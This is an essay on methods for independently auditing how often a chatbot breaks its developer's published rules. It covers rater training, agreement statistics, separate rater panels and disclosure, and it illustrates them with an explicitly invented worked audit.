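*Data Annotation as Measurement* argues that labeling is a form of measurement and that agreement leaves most of a measurement's quality untested. One interviewee had worked on a project labeling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Interruptions made single sentences hard to label, so the team switched to longer passages, expecting better agreement. A stereotype repeated three times in an exchange then counted only once. Repetition probably affects listeners, so the labels lost relevant information, and the team couldn't have detected that loss by measuring agreement.

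To check convergent validity, researchers can compare labels with a separate measure of the same quality. Labels for overconfidence, for example, should correlate with a separate count of the claims that specialists dispute. Discriminant validity means that labels don't correlate too strongly with things they aren't supposed to measure, such as an answer's length or the rater's identity. In some widely used language benchmarks, researchers could predict which annotator had written an example, so the data had captured personal habits along with language skills.

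Running both checks before and after training makes them more informative. If raters have become better judges of overconfidence, their ratings should correlate more strongly with disputed claims. Agreement will also rise if they have only learned to fail long answers, but then their ratings will correlate more strongly with length. The measurement of disputed claims has to be valid itself and come from people the trainers didn't teach.

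### When the standard is a matter of values

Of the five tests, only the one with known items needs a correct answer. The comparisons with newcomers, with a second team, and of reasons and of labels before and after training don't need one, but they can show only where a reading came from and how far it extends, not whether it is right. Convergent validity doesn't need a correct answer either, but it does require a trustworthy measurement of something related.

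For some standards, nobody can supply a correct answer. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that an AI should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Any clarification would favor someone's understanding of those values. If two separately trained teams read the principle differently, the organizer learns that the text permits both readings. More training could make the teams agree, but it wouldn't show which reading was correct. The organizer can still find out who chose the reading, whether they had the authority to do so, and how other people would label the same answers.

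Even then, much of what raters judge is factual. Raters with different values may disagree about whether an answer is condescending, but they can still check whether it explains something the user had already explained. Researchers can test raters on such factual questions, using items with known answers, and report judgments of condescension separately, including any disagreement.

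## How an independent audit should handle trained agreement

An outside auditor who wants to know how often a chatbot breaks its developer's rules could use untrained raters or the developer's own, but neither group is good enough alone. Suppose 4 percent of the answers violate the rules and untrained raters misjudge 15 percent of answers, as in the earlier worked example. Each rater would mark about 18 percent of the answers as violations, mostly by misjudging acceptable ones. A majority vote of five such raters would still put the violation rate at 6.4 percent. Developer-trained raters make far fewer mistakes, but the rate they report depends on how the developer taught them to read the rules.

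The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, sees a similar trade-off in outside assessments generally, because a developer's own teams know their systems in depth while outsiders can offer methodological independence. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, objecting more bluntly that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

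An auditor can use both kinds of knowledge by running separate panels and keeping their results apart. To do this, the auditor has to decide what each panel's violation rate is supposed to measure.

### Two audit questions

An auditor can ask whether a system meets the standard as its author interprets it, or as an informed outsider would understand the published text. An informed outsider knows the subject, as a physician does when judging medical answers, but hasn't learned the developer's interpretation from its staff.

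The policy author's reading matters most to the developer's managers, who want to know whether the model does what they intended. Customers and regulators have only the published text. If a company publishes a compliance rate beside a policy, most people will assume the rate describes compliance with the policy as they read it.

A developer may interpret its own policy but can't hold customers to exceptions they haven't seen. An audit against the developer's reading must therefore follow that interpretation, even where it seems odd, but an audit against the published text need not. If the developer publishes an exception, outsiders will apply it too, and the two audits' rates should converge.

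### What current standards require of raters

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, published *Best Practice* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers evaluations that software scores automatically. It recommends that evaluators who use an AI judge validate its scores against human judgments on a representative sample, but it has no rules on who trains the people making those judgments or whether they should be independent of the developer. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it does not cover audits of whether a model follows rules.

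Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models commit to having independent external evaluators test those models, with some exceptions. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk they are testing for and experience with model evaluations, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. But the chapter's appendix on model evaluations doesn't cover who trains the people labeling a model's answers, so an independent firm could apparently meet the requirements while relying on raters the developer had trained.

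More detailed rules may follow. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July 2026, on independence and qualification requirements for external evaluators. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

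BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard, separates the party responsible for a system, the party that measures it, and the practitioner who gives independent assurance. In a chatbot audit, the raters and their trainers do the measuring. An auditor who trains a panel and then vouches for its labels fills two of these roles, so someone needs to check the auditor's training as well as the developer's.

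### Records to request from the developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI audits as based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Discussions of access often focus on the model itself. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed draft EU rules that would give evaluators access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, along with whatever access the developer's own employees have. But model weights don't show how the developer's raters learned to apply its policy, so an auditor also needs records of the rating process.

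| Record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Every version of the guidelines, with dates | Whether the developer added exceptions after labeling began |
| Training items and their official scores | Whether the scores follow from the written rules |
| First-round labels | How often raters agreed before discussion |
| Notes from calibration meetings | Which rulings never reached the guidelines |
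| Removed raters, their labels and the reasons | Whether removal changed the violation rate |
| The stopping rule and agreement in every round | How many attempts the team needed |
| Share of labels changed in adjudication, by direction | How far the published rate depends on the adjudicator |

The last row can matter a lot when violations are rare. If adjudicators change only 3 percent of labels, but always from fail to pass, they could lower the violation rate from 7 percent to 4 percent.

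The auditor should also ask about checks that nobody wrote up. Eight of the ten researchers interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* had looked through a sample of labels to see whether they seemed right, but such checks were usually informal and unpublished. Someone at the developer may have noticed a problem this way. Interviewees also felt they often needed high agreement for third parties to accept their labels, even when they doubted it was the best sign of quality. An auditor who asked only for a kappa would add to the pressure to show high agreement.

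Developers may refuse to hand over guidelines they consider confidential. They sometimes have good reasons, since detailed rules about weapons could help people get around those rules. The EU code's requirement that evaluators protect commercial secrets suggests a compromise. The auditor would read everything under a confidentiality agreement and publish a description of any rule that substantially changes the violation rate, without quoting the guidelines. If the developer still refuses, the auditor can work from the published text and state that the developer withheld the records needed to verify its own figure.

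### Preparing the panels

The auditor needs three panels. The first consists of the developer's existing raters. The second learns from trainers who have never worked for the developer. The third is smaller and receives no instruction beyond the published standard and any published guidelines.

The auditor should not recruit new raters from the developer's usual contractor, because they might already know the developer's unwritten rules. The auditor should ask applicants about earlier work for the developer and choose people with the knowledge an informed outsider would have. The raters should also be independent of the auditor. Im lists the fact that both annotators worked for the same organization as a threat to validity.

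The independently trained panel should not see the developer's confidential guidelines before it labels the audit sample. Its trainers write their own guidelines from the published text and lead the calibration meetings, where they could easily create a consensus of their own. One safeguard is to let trainers settle a disagreement only by citing a passage in the published text. If no passage settles it, they record the question as open and let raters use their own judgment. This will lower agreement, but it prevents the auditor from filling gaps in the policy without disclosing it.

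The documents-only panel is then a check on the auditor. If independently trained raters consistently pass or fail a kind of answer that documents-only raters treat differently, the auditor's training may have added a rule. Documents-only raters first practice without feedback, as in the earlier test with fresh raters.

Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024), by contrast, consider it acceptable to keep only coders who match an expert "gold-standard" coder, because an expert can prevent misunderstandings that coders share. Their paper, *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, is about how psychologists label interviews, videos and other open-ended material. In an audit, however, the expert would probably be the developer's or auditor's trainer, and the panel would then share that trainer's reading. Removing raters who fail comprehension checks or miss planted factual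 errors is safer, with the cutoff fixed beforehand.

All this takes time and money. At Ariel and Laban's limit of 60 answers a day, each rater would need 17 working days to label 1,000 answers. Under the EU code, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, which would leave three days for everything else. The auditor could save time by having the documents-only panel label only a few hundred answers, including many on which the other panels disagree. Im similarly chose 120 of 2,160 conversations, partly by how automated evaluators had disagreed about them, then weighted the results to represent the full set. The auditor would also have to weight the sample, because disputed answers would otherwise count for too much.

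If money is still short, labeling fewer answers seems better than dropping the independent panel. A smaller sample widens the margin of error, which the auditor can calculate. Without an independent panel, the auditor cannot estimate how much the developer's reading changes the result.

### Calibrating and labeling

Before training starts, the auditor fixes the number of calibration rounds, say two rounds of 50 answers each, and holds no more, whatever the kappa. Im also declared the procedure for a single meeting in advance. Conry-Murray and colleagues would allow another test if raters miss the target, as long as researchers report every attempt. That is reasonable in a study that needs usable labels, but an auditor also wants to know whether the published text is clear enough to apply. Any disagreement that remains between independent raters after the planned rounds is part of the result.

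Practice answers have to come from outside the audit sample. Conry-Murray and colleagues warn that testing raters on material they have already discussed inflates agreement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has a similar rule for evaluators who adjust their prompts, and calls failing to use separate data for the final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes. If 4 to 9 percent of answers are violations, 100 randomly chosen practice answers would contain only about 4 to 9 violations. The auditor should therefore add likely violations to the practice set and warn raters that the audit sample will contain a different proportion.

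The auditor then freezes the guidelines. If raters later meet a case the guidelines don't cover, they note it and choose a label as best they can. Changing the rules halfway through would mean judging the first 500 answers by one standard and the rest by another.

All panels label the same answers in the same screen layout, without conferring or seeing each other's labels. When they fail an answer, raters name the rule it broke. The auditor withholds the name of the AI system where possible, much as Im hid which model produced each conversation. The developer's raters should receive the answers only when labeling begins, so their trainers can't prepare them for specific cases.

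Conry-Murray and colleagues recommend regular discussion to keep coders' judgments from diverging during long projects. An auditor who wants independent labels can instead show raters some early answers again near the end and check whether their judgments have changed. The auditor keeps every first-round label, including those from raters who later leave the panel.

### A worked report

In this invented audit, a published policy says a chatbot must not discourage people from seeking medical care. Three panels judge the same 1,000 answers. The table gives averages, and the last two rows are calculated from the rates and kappas, assuming that raters within a panel fail the same number of answers.

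| | Developer-trained | Independently trained | Documents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Violation rate | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| Kappa within the panel | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Raw agreement within the panel | 98.3% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| Chance that a second rater confirms a violation | 79% | 72% | 50% |

The developer-trained panel's ratings show only that about 4 percent of the answers violate the policy as the developer teaches it, and that the developer's raters apply that reading consistently. Their higher kappa doesn't make 4 percent a better estimate of how often the chatbot violates the published policy.

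The auditor has to rule out carelessness as the reason for the independent panel's 8 percent violation rate. When violations are rare, mistakes on acceptable answers raise the measured rate, as they did with the untrained raters above. If there were really only 40 violations, and every independent rater found all 40 but also failed 40 acceptable answers at random, each would report 8 percent. Two raters would rarely make the same mistakes, though, so their kappa would be only 0.48. The actual kappa of 0.70 means that these raters are failing many of the same additional answers for a shared reason, which may come from the policy or from the auditor's training.

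The documents-only panel's 9 percent is much weaker evidence by itself. If these raters also found all 40 violations and each failed 50 other answers at random, their kappa would be 0.42, close to the 0.45 they achieved. So carelessness could explain nearly all of the other answers they failed.

Kappa between the independently trained and documents-only panels is 0.52, which is 93 percent of what their internal agreement would allow. The panel that read only the published text therefore mostly fails the same kinds of answers as the panel the auditor trained, so the auditor's training is unlikely to have created the higher rate.

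As in the earlier comparison of two teams, kappa between the developer-trained and independently trained panels is 0.42, or 57 percent of what their internal agreement would allow. Part of the shortfall arises because the panels find violations at different rates. Even if the independent raters failed every answer that the developer's raters failed, kappa could not exceed 0.65. The auditor should report both violation rates beside kappa, since kappa alone doesn't show which panel is stricter.

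The kappa of 0.45 also doesn't prove that the policy is vague or that the documents-only raters are incompetent, since kappa tends to be low when one label dominates. In simulations by Conry-Murray and colleagues, two good coders' kappa fell from 0.67 to 0.42 when one category grew from 50 to 90 percent of the items. The researchers suggest also reporting raw agreement in such cases. In this audit, raw agreement comes mostly from passes, so auditors should report it with the last row of the table.

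With 1,000 answers, the four-point gap between the developer-trained and independently trained panels has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so it is too large to be due to chance in which answers the auditor sampled. The one-point gap between the independently trained and documents-only panels is about as large as its margin of error, so it may be due to chance.

These margins don't account for the choice of raters. Four independent raters who each failed 6 percent of answers and one who failed 16 percent would also average 8 percent, and a different fifth rater might have halved the gap. The auditor therefore has to publish the share of answers each rater failed.

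The table does not show that the developer hid half of its violations or that its reading of the policy is wrong. The auditor also should not average the panels' rates, because the resulting 7 percent would not be the violation rate under anyone's reading.

### When the panels differ

To find out why the rates differ, the auditor examines the answers the panels disagree on. Suppose most independently trained raters failed 48 answers that most developer-trained raters passed. The possible causes call for different responses. *Data Annotation as Measurement* distinguishes rater mistakes, instructions that allow more than one label, items that contain too little information, judgments that depend on personal values, and raters who don't belong to the intended population.

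In eight of the 48 cases, the independent raters simply made a mistake. Another six refer to a photograph that nobody on the panels could see. In the remaining 34, the chatbot reassures someone about a symptom without mentioning medical care. Independent raters cited the rule against discouraging people from seeking care, while developer-trained raters had learned that not mentioning a doctor doesn't count as discouragement.

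The auditor should leave the policy as it is and report its ambiguity to the developer as a finding, whereas an organizer who wanted consistent labels would now clarify the instructions. A joint meeting to reconcile the panels would destroy the evidence of that ambiguity.

Two further checks can establish where the developer's reading comes from. First, the auditor gives the independent raters the developer's confidential guidelines and has them relabel the 34 disputed answers, mixed with others so they don't stand out. If the raters now pass the disputed answers, the exemption is in the written guidelines, where other people can learn it. If the raters still fail those answers, the exemption probably exists only in the developer's training sessions.

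The second check is to ask the people responsible for the policy to judge the 34 answers separately and in writing, before they learn how the panels voted. If they pass the answers, the developer-trained panel has learned the author's reading. If they fail the answers, a trainer or contractor has introduced an exemption that the author doesn't accept, and 4 percent is the wrong rate even under the author's reading.

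The auditor can also calculate how much this question affects the result. Counting the 34 answers as acceptable would lower the independent panel's rate from 8 percent to between 4.6 and 6.0 percent, depending on how many of the five raters had failed each one. Most of the gap therefore comes from disagreement over whether silence about medical care can count as discouragement. The developer could settle that for future audits by adding a sentence to the policy.

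If both trained panels had agreed and the documents-only panel had disagreed with them, its raters might have lacked a skill that both groups of trainers taught, or both groups of trainers might have added the same assumption. Planted errors with known answers could show whether the documents-only raters were worse at the task.

If the three panels had failed different answers, the published text might be too open to interpretation to support a single rate, and the auditor should report the range. If they had all failed the same answers, the auditor could be fairly confident that the reading comes from the text, though the raters could still all share a mistake.

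### What the report should disclose

Researchers who label open-ended material often explain poorly how they did it. Conry-Murray and colleagues examined 956 articles from four leading psychology journals and found 200 in which people had coded such material. Of these, 79 percent gave information about agreement, but only 36 percent supplied a coding manual, and 23 percent supplied one with enough detail.

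They also simulated what they call kappa-hacking, or inflating agreement through selective choices. Four mediocre coders had an average kappa of 0.64, but the best pair reached 0.70 more than 30 percent of the time. With six coders, this happened 52 percent of the time. Adding a category that everyone can easily recognize, such as missing data, raised one pair's kappa from 0.37 to 0.55 when a quarter of the items fell into it. An auditor could inflate kappa in the same way by counting blank replies or obvious refusals as agreement.

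Conry-Murray and colleagues recommend reporting how researchers selected the material, what each category meant, who the coders were, the results of every agreement test, and how the team decided the final labels. Even their own sample report leaves out a figure. It gives kappas of 0.76 and 0.81 for two of three research assistants, who went on to code the remaining data, but no kappa for the third.

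For an audit of AI outputs, those recommendations and the problems described above suggest disclosing at least the following:

- which reading of the standard each violation rate measures;
- how the auditor chose the answers, and how many there were;
- who recruited, employed and trained each panel, and which documents its raters had;
- the planned and actual number of calibration rounds, with the agreement in each;
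- raw agreement and kappa for first-round labels, within and between panels, and every rater's violation rate;
- any raters the auditor removed, the reason, and the results with their labels included;
- the frozen guidelines, and the questions that the published text left open;
- how the auditor combined labels, and how many changed in adjudication and in which direction;
- any records that the developer refused to provide.

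Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly proposes that evaluators disclose enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. How much to standardize such reports is unsettled. Participants in a discussion described by the UK AI Security Institute thought templates could be useful but left open how flexible they should be.

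Most of these items can go in an appendix with the labels themselves. The summary still has to make clear that there is more than one rate, and why. For the invented audit, it might read:

Three panels judged the same 1,000 answers without conferring. Developer-trained raters failed 4 percent of them on average (kappa 0.78), independently trained raters failed 8 percent (kappa 0.70), and raters who had only the published policy failed 9 percent (kappa 0.45). Most of the difference between the two trained panels comes from answers that reassure users about a symptom without mentioning medical care. The developer teaches its raters to pass these answers, but the published policy does not specify whether they are acceptable.
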